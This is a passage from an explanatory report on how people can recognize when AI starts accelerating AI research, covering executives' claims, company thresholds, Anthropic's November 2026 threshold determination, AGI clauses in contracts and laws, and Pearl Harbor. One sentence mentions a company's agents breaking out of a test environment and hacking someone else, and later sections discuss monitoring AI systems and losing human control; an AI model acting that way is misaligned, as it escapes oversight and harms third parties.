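Pichai went further than Brin on Alphabet's October 28 earnings call. He expected "the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI," according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. The Chinese transcript in 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026) shows that the head of investor relations had opened the call with the standard warning that forecasts could prove wrong and that Alphabet was not committing to update them.

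Pichai also had a lot of spending to justify. Alphabet had spent about $51 billion on capital investment that quarter and had paid out about $9 billion more cash than it took in. Management expected to invest significantly more in 2027. Despite Pichai's forecast, Alphabet's shares fell almost 9% in after-hours trading, which ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) describes as a first reaction to the results.

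He was more specific about the recent past, saying that the teams behind Chrome, advertising and search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A false claim about past results is riskier than a bad forecast, so this claim deserves more weight. But it covers only a few weeks, and those teams build Google's products rather than its AI models.

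A month later, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement was responsible for much of the quality and speed of the Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the loop ran by itself. There had been four releases between October 13 and November 18. The later models may have benefited more than Argon had, but the number of releases isn't proof of this, because a company can present the same progress as one model or four.

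### Zuckerberg and Huang on slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both doubted the case for a slowdown, and both had business reasons to. A slowdown could preserve the lead of companies that Meta wants to overtake, and fewer large training runs would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips. Huang had also declared that AGI had arrived. That claim helps to sell chips, as does his doubt about a slowdown, though the two positions may seem at odds.

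He also had an interest in how worried American officials were. In December 2025, after months of his lobbying, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials who believed a crunch period was close would have had more reason to refuse.

Either man could still be right, but their opinions alone add little evidence. A listener should look for arguments that can be checked without trusting the speaker, such as Naam's calculations from company data.

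### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Critics often complain that AI companies warn about catastrophe to advertise their products. The best argument for this is that a company warning about a machine too powerful to control is also claiming to have built a very powerful one. The warning attracts free coverage and suggests that a careful company should build the technology before a careless one does. The company may also give up very little by issuing it. METR found no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by October, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not pace its progress on its own.

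However, if talk of danger helped sell shares, a company would be expected to emphasize it in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its own. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky was also warning about advanced AI long before companies were selling chatbots.

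The falling stocks are weaker evidence than they may seem, since a marketing campaign can fail, and a company might accept a fall across the industry in return for rules that protect its lead. But the complaint fits a vague claim to be near self-improvement, which is good publicity, much better than it fits a report that a company's own agents broke out of a test environment and hacked someone else. Such a report makes the company look bad and gives lawmakers a reason to act, so listeners should discount it much less. A speaker with something to gain may still be telling the truth, so the right response is to look for other evidence rather than assume the opposite.

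### Why governments might exaggerate or deny

Governments that fear losing a race have reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. In the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, although the United States was ahead. A similar mistake about AI could lead both sides to hurry.

Dependence on AI investment, by contrast, gives governments a reason to deny that a crunch period has begun. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. Officials who announced that a dangerous period had begun might trigger the market fall they feared. Lau and colleagues describe the US government's close involvement with Nvidia by November 2026. After Huang resigned over a scandal, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, and President Trump and Vice President Vance successfully pressed its directors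 to reinstate him. Trump's motive is unclear, and several senators demanded to know it.

Officials who want a military advantage may prefer to keep new AI abilities secret. Pichai said that the US government was testing Google's Carbon model before its wider release, so some officials may learn of new abilities before the public does. If those abilities were useful for cyberattacks, announcing them would warn potential targets.

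Policies can be more informative than speeches, but they are ambiguous too. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. That is more than OpenAI had in early 2025. A government that believed the race was about to be decided probably wouldn't approve such sales, unless it thought the revenue or China's continued dependence on American chips mattered more. In November, the same department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The change could reflect new beliefs about AI, or just pressure from Congress.

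China's government has conflicting incentives. Suggesting that China is close behind the United States in AI would imply that export controls had failed, but it could also provoke tighter ones. American leaders might feel less urgency if the government suggested that China was far behind. Silence would be consistent with China being either close or far behind.

### What employees can do

Employees may know that a company's public account is wrong. Most of the researchers interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, thought recursive self-improvement could begin within three to 12 months, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*. The interviews are useful evidence of opinion inside the companies, but people risk little by speaking to an interviewer, and those who are worried may be more willing to talk.

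Some employees have risked much more. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Signing is safer in a larger group, such as the more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026, because an employer can't easily punish them all. A larger group is also less likely to be just a few people with a grudge, although many of its members may be relying on the same rumors.

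Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but a sudden doubling in the pace of research is not illegal. California's newer protections mainly cover employees who work on safety risks.

Suppose Halden tells the public that its research is proceeding at the usual pace, but one of its engineers has records showing that the pace has doubled. If Halden's shares trade publicly, she may be able to report the statement as misleading to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act adds protection for people who go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. If Halden has said nothing about its pace, her case is much weaker. Listing its shares therefore gives a company more reason to exaggerate, but also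 makes it safer for staff to object.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety, even if that failure breaks no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. It might not cover the engineer either, since a faster pace is not obviously a "specific danger."

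Legal protection also depends on proving why an employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, outsiders can rarely prove retaliation in such cases, and other employees may keep quiet.

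Mandatory audits would depend less on employees' willingness to risk their jobs. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, Halden would have to show an auditor the engineer's records whether or not she came forward.

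## Company thresholds for AI-accelerated research and how one was declared met

An auditor could establish how fast Halden's research was going, but someone would still have to decide what pace is too fast. A company can decide this in advance by setting a threshold, a level of capability or acceleration at which its policy calls for particular measures. Halden might write in January that if its models start improving twice as fast as before, it will tighten security and delay its next training run.

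If a company writes its rule in January, nobody knows yet which product launch it will delay, so staff have less reason to argue for a lenient one. If the pace of research doubles in June, they only have to agree that it has doubled, because they have already agreed on the response. This works only if the rule is specific. If the threshold is "significant acceleration," they will still have to argue in June about what counts.

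### What three companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research automation. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What meets the threshold | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its researchers, or progress at twice the earlier rate plausibly due to AI | Anthropic | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and public risk reports |
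| OpenAI, "High" | A model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The same | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
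| Google DeepMind | AI that makes progress much faster than in 2020–2024 (twice as fast, for example), or that could replace any of Google's AI research teams | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

The same pace could meet one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. Suppose Halden's models gained an average of 10 index points a year from 2020 to 2024, and their best sustained rate was 15 a year, in 2024. AI has since raised the rate to 25. That is 2.5 times the 2020–2024 average, so Halden would meet a threshold like DeepMind's. It would need 30 points a year to meet Anthropic's and about 75 to meet OpenAI's Critical level.

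OpenAI's High level doesn't depend on the company's overall pace of research. In November 2026, OpenAI classified its new model Astra 6.2 as High for self-improvement in its system card. If the company was still using the 2025 definition, this means the model was a very good assistant to its researchers, not that research at OpenAI had doubled in speed. OpenAI's own index suggested a much smaller change. Someone who read the classification alongside Anthropic's announcement the same month could easily think the two companies had reported the same thing.

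### Anthropic's definition of a doubling

Zinner describes both ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The company declared the threshold met because of the pace of progress. It did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, close to replacing all of its research staff.

According to Cotra's summary of that part of the July policy, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings two years' worth at the earlier rate.

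Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the test stricter, because one year of fast progress before AI helped much permanently raises the threshold. The word "plausibly" makes the test easier to meet. METR's 80% figure for AI's share was a subjective judgment, but the policy doesn't require proof.

According to Zinner, the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The doubling would not count if Anthropic had gained a one-time benefit from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggested, and its pace then stayed at the new level. Anthropic therefore has to forecast future acceleration even after it has observed the doubling.

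The policy also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI to keep progress at twice its old rate. Her estimate is higher than the four to nine times needed to reach that rate because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

### From the February report to the November filing

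Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's original review, published in May, also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer, more than six percent of the sample, as a "no."

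More seriously, the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic's February conclusion was probably right, but its method could have missed the change it was supposed to detect.

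The next risk report, published on August 14, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining it. The report also disclosed the unreleased Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore first learned of Model 2 from the August report, not from METR's November assessment.

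thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed part of it because Anthropic invited it to. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more but did not find a sustained doubling.

The company's position then changed within about two weeks:

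- **October 26.** Anthropic's first public prospectus warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2.** An amended version said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that the company had failed to identify such an acceleration at the time in the past.
- **November 5.** METR published its assessment. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including "where we stand against our Responsible Scaling Policy," in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces.
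- **November 9.** The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- **November 10.** A second amendment said that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

In the last filing, Anthropic also dropped the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not name the future models there, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its share sale could have missed the determination.

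### Whether recognition took 118 days

In its November review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 15 models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, 118 days passed before the company said so publicly.

This is only one reading of the record. July 15 is the date the August report covered, and nobody has identified it as the day anything changed. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. November 10 is only the filing date, and if Anthropic decided right after its November 2 filing, the delay would be about 110 days.

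| Start of the count | Days until November 10 | What one would have to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | About 400 | Anthropic met the threshold as soon as its scores began to climb faster |
| July 15, 2026 | 118 | The July models had crossed it |
| August 14, 2026 | 88 | The evidence behind the August report was already sufficient |
| October 29, 2026 | 12 | The evidence became sufficient only as METR finished its work |
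| A date still to come | None | Current models had not crossed it, and Anthropic declared early |

The first row is the least likely, because METR thought causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. The last row is closest to Anthropic's own account, since the company based its determination on future models. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range without the redacted evidence. The better-documented failure is that Anthropic missed an earlier acceleration while it was happening, as it admitted on November 2.

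### Why thresholds based on trends respond late

A threshold based on observed progress will be met late even if the company measures that progress perfectly. Suppose Halden's pace of progress doubles on January 1, and the company compares its progress over the past 12 months with its old yearly rate. On April 1, those 12 months include nine slow months and three fast ones, so the measured speed-up is only 1.25x. It reaches 1.5x on July 1 and 2x the following January.

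If the pace instead rises smoothly and doubles every year, the 12-month comparison shows a doubling between five and six months after the pace has doubled. By then research is about 2.8 times as fast as it was at the start. Halden could use a shorter period. But if it finishes a model every two months, a three-month comparison depends on only one or two models, and an unusually good one could set off a false alarm.

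The scores also come late, because they reflect research already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators."

The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act before the trend is complete. That probably made the November declaration earlier, since the company thought its newest released model was still below the threshold. But a forecast is much easier to dispute than a year of scores. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast that its progress would slow, and outsiders who couldn't see the forecast would have trouble objecting.

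### What the determination changed

Anthropic said in its November 10 filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy already contained plans for this situation, which 80,000 Hours summarizes as making its AI harder to steal and monitoring all of its AI development. Anthropic calls the second goal "eyes on everything." The company would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. The prospectus warns that people at the company might lose the ability to understand and control some of its processes, which is a good reason for this monitoring.

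Anthropic had finished one of the planned tasks before it declared the threshold met. It had promised to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished it on October 6, almost three months early. The system tests safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and doesn't help anyone keep up with faster AI research.

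Larger changes came on November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety research.

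Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as first steps toward the laws he was proposing. The actions came 20 days after the determination, which makes a connection plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show that meeting the threshold led Anthropic to act. Anthropic also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

The delay is a substantial drawback. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, six weeks of progress equaled about 12 weeks at the old rate. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

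The 14-day rule is a much weaker limit. If each model had to wait 14 days before it could help build the next, and training took no time, 26 generations would fit into a year. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six. A waiting period mainly gives people time to study a new model before they rely on it. Research can continue in the meantime with the previous model.

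### Published measures without limits

Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates and how often people have to intervene. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) pointed out that neither company had said what value of these measures would make it impose limits. Claude's share could rise from 26% to 60% without triggering a response. Anthropic has its separate threshold for overall progress, but the evidence behind it is much harder for outsiders to follow than the published measures.

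Nobody knows which threshold value would be dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher, one of 25 people surveyed, who said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. If Halden promised to stop when AI wrote 90% of its code, it might stop while people still directed all of the important research, or carry on while AI made the important decisions in the other 10%.

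Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of whether people still understand the research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people would have to know the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody in the field can fully explain. If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose permission to release anything.

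A failed audit would have an immediate consequence, so the company would not have to wait for a trend or agree on how much of its progress came from AI. But a company whose staff understood all of the faster work could double its pace and still pass every audit, so the audits would be useful alongside a threshold for acceleration but would not replace it well.

### Whether companies can revise their own thresholds

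In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, about eight and a half months before it declared the research threshold met. Semafor reported at the time that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down. Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it would publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

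Anthropic argues that pausing alone would accomplish little if less careful companies kept going. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." This position is reasonable for a company in a race, but it also means that Anthropic removed the most burdensome consequence of a threshold less than a year before reaching one.

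Removing the requirement to stop training may have made Anthropic more willing to be honest. A company that has to stop training when it declares a threshold met has a strong reason to keep finding that it is just below the threshold. Anthropic could make its declaration in November without stopping any training. A threshold with mild consequences may therefore provide a more reliable warning but do less to slow development.

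Companies also need some freedom to correct bad thresholds. For example, a threshold that covered only full automation would have missed a doubling in the pace of research at a company where people still directed the work. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could weaken its thresholds without rewriting the framework.

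Anthropic keeps a public archive of roadmap goals that it has completed or significantly changed. The archive makes changes easier to notice, but nobody outside the company has to approve them. A company could bind itself more firmly by committing to wait six months before any weaker threshold takes effect, so that it couldn't relax a threshold just before crossing it.

A company can't change a law, or an AGI clause in a contract with another party, on its own. Amodei now wants Congress to set the speed limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that this would make the regulator a single point of failure. He also thought that rules aimed only at the leading companies would let those companies write them. That second concern is a good reason for people outside the industry to choose the baseline, the index and the size of the speed-up that counts, since small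 changes to any of these could determine whether a company has crossed the threshold.

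## Definitions of AGI in contracts and laws

The parties to a contract can still agree to remove its AGI clause. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a clause for almost seven years, rewrote it at least twice and apparently dropped it in April 2026, before it took effect.

Institutions define AGI so that everyone can recognize the point at which money, rights or duties change hands. An investor might want a share of a company's ordinary products, while the founders want to keep control of anything far more powerful. They can make a deal if they agree in advance how to tell the two apart. Legislators need a similar distinction when they want strict rules for only the most capable systems.

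### How OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies." The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

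Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out questions this definition leaves open, including what "most" means and whether anyone could measure the result before people used the system in real jobs. Economic value also changes once AI does the work. Suppose an economy pays $100 billion for all its work, and an AI meets the definition by outperforming people at tasks worth $60 billion. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, they are worth $6 billion out of a new total of $46 billion. The same system now outperforms people at only 13% of the work by value, so the fall in prices means it no longer meets the definition.

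A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI's systems also had to generate maximum returns of about $100 billion for early investors. The wording that Willison quotes required only "the ability to generate" those profits. Someone would have to forecast that ability, since accountants can measure only actual profit. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from many narrow products, or nothing from a superhuman AI researcher that it kept for its own use.

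The total that investors could claim was also rising. According to California Insider, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 listed a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, increasing by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases, the target would be about $191 billion. If the AGI test used the same target, the test would have become harder each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

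In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. Those research rights gave Microsoft, an outsider, a contractual claim to models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, but Microsoft would have lost that claim at about the time those models mattered most.

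Under the latest terms, dated April 27, 2026, Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce AGI.

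The table applies each version to GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI's president linked to the arrival of AGI in September.

| Terms | What they test | Who gains from an early declaration | Likely result for Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Ability at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Disputed, probably not AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Not AGI on actual profits, disputed on "ability" |
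| October 2025 | The panel's judgment of OpenAI's declaration | OpenAI | Unknown, and no review unless OpenAI declared |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Neither company | No decision needed |

Astra probably fails the ability test because OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and because much valuable work, such as nursing and plumbing, requires physical labor. On profits, The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029.

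### What an early or late declaration was worth

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20% of revenue, would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. For every $10 billion of yearly revenue, verification a year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it would in principle have recovered about $0.5 billion of that through its shares and lost the other $1.5 billion.

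Each company's opinion matched its interests. During negotiations, OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, according to a press report summarized by OODA Loop. Nadella had also dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% growth in the world economy. Both sides may have been sincere, but neither would have been a good judge, so the panel was a sensible solution, although OpenAI still controlled when the panel would have a claim to judge.

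OpenAI's leaders could also claim AGI informally without triggering the clause. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, yet the revenue payments continued. By the time Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang made similar claims in September 2026, the panel was gone. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A formal declaration under the October terms would have required outside experts to examine OpenAI's evidence.

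AGI may still be a condition in another deal. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. OpenAI would again gain from an early declaration of AGI, since it would receive the money sooner.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have required a court to decide whether AGI existed. When he first sued in 2024, he claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI (Fortune, 2024). His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, quotes Microsoft scientists who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. That phrase could support either side, depending on whether lawyers stressed "early" or "incomplete." The commentator Siegler found it wild that a jury with little knowledge of the technology might have to define AGI. At the 2026 trial, the judge told jurors that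 "this isn't a technical case," according to The Information. The case concerned whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity, so the trial could proceed without a ruling on whether AGI existed.

### What laws measure instead

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models," a category broader than AGI that covers any model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as their capabilities or number of users.

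Training runs reached roughly that size with GPT-4's generation, so the threshold covers models that companies have been building since about 2023. A model that could automate AI research would probably exceed it, but so would many models that couldn't.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The revenue test spares small companies, but a developer with rich backers could also avoid the strictest requirements by using its models only for its own research and selling nothing.

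US federal law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*). This definition covers both Astra and a program that recommends films, so it can't be used to identify the point where AI becomes far more capable. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by April 2026. Because the deadline was a calendar date, nobody had to decide first whether AGI existed.

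An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 provides for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to a summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Secret tests are harder for companies to train on, but outsiders can't check the results. Officials may also feel pressure to keep any thresholds high, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives rapid deployment of the "best and safest tech" as the administration's goal.

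### One model under three kinds of trigger

A law or contract can set its trigger by what goes into a system, what the system can do in tests, or what happens once people use it. Suppose the invented company Halden trains a model from January to the end of April on 50,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips do about 2.2 × 10^24 operations a day, so the model passes the EU's compute threshold within five days and California's after 46. Training uses about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in total.

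Halden's researchers start using the model in May, and the pace of their research doubles at once. Outside testers finish their work in June. Halden releases the model in September and makes $2 billion a month in profit from it.

| Trigger | When the model meets it | How clear it is | How Halden could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training used over 10^26 operations | Mid-February | Very clear, given honest records | Stop just short, or use more efficient methods |
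| Completes half of a set of week-long research projects | June | Depends on the tasks, tools and scoring | Delay the tests, or limit the model's tools |
| Research over 12 months is twice as fast as before | The following May | Depends on the index and the baseline | Credit new staff or chips |
| $100 billion in total profits | More than four years after release | Clear once auditors have approved the accounts | Spend the money on chips |

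The compute trigger is the earliest, and Halden could report its plans before training starts. But compute is a weak measure of what a model can do. If Halden's methods become three times as efficient every year, it can train an equally capable model a year later with about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. After three years it needs about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's too. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the one it originally covered, while still covering larger but mediocre ones. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but each reduction also covers more harmless models.

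A capability test comes closer to measuring what people want to know, but small choices about how to run it can decide the result. If a rule had set the line at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have failed with the standard software and passed with OpenAI's memory features. A company would choose the memory features if it wanted to declare AGI and the standard software if it feared regulation. The rule therefore has to specify the software, the budget and who runs the test.

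Observed effects are the best evidence that something important has happened, but they are the last evidence to appear. By the time the 12-month comparison confirmed the doubling, Halden would have used up all the time in Cotra's default estimate, and the profit test would take far longer.

These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Crossing the compute line could require Halden to submit its model for testing. If the model passed the test, Halden could then have to report how fast its research was going, and a doubling of that speed would lead to limits on further training. The early, crude trigger would only require Halden to produce evidence, so a false alarm would do little harm.

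### Whether a definition helps anyone recognize the change

A good definition can help by giving someone a duty to check and a deadline for answering. It can also lead people to argue about what the words mean instead of what AI is doing, especially when billions of dollars depend on the answer. Reuters compares the OpenAI clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what one bond covered. Later bonds relied more on simple measurements, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies often promise extra payments if the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

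Plain triggers reduce disputes, but they can miss the event that people care about. If a storm flooded a city but the wind at the chosen station stayed just below the limit, the bond would pay nothing. Pharmaceutical deals work well because an outside agency already makes a formal decision on each drug. No agency certifies AGI, so the parties to an AI contract have to create their own judge or accept a cruder measure.

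AGI is also a poor marker for a crunch period. AI research is a small part of the economy, so AI could automate nearly all of it at one company while people were still better at most other work. A panel applying the charter's definition could then correctly find that AGI had not arrived, and officials waiting for its verdict would miss the start of the crunch period. A definition based on the share of research that AI does, or on how fast the research is going, would be a better marker.

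Who has to prove the case may matter as much as the wording of the definition. Under the October 2025 terms, nothing changed until OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed, so any doubt left the existing terms in place. Under the EU's law, by contrast, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold has extra duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception, so it gains little by prolonging an argument about definitions.

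## How past surprises were recognized or missed

Officials had to recognize many of the past century's surprises from incomplete evidence, and some were much quicker than others. A few famous cases can show how people miss such changes and what has helped people recognize them, but not how often people miss them.

### Pearl Harbor

In late 1941, the United States could read Japan's diplomatic codes and its leaders expected war, but they did not expect the raid on Pearl Harbor on December 7, which killed 2,403 Americans. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the failure by distinguishing signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, which is everything else that arrives at the same time, including signs that point to the wrong danger. She argued that Washington had the relevant information, but far more that was irrelevant.

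Of the messages about ship movements that the United States deciphered between August 1 and December 6, 59 concerned the Philippines, 23 the Panama Canal and only 20 Pearl Harbor, according to The New York Review of Books. An analyst who counted messages would have expected an attack on the Philippines, and would have been partly right, since Japan attacked there a few hours after Pearl Harbor. In a warning on November 27, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, the Navy said to expect an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The army commander in Hawaii received a similar warning and prepared for sabotage, and Washington didn't tell him that this was not enough.

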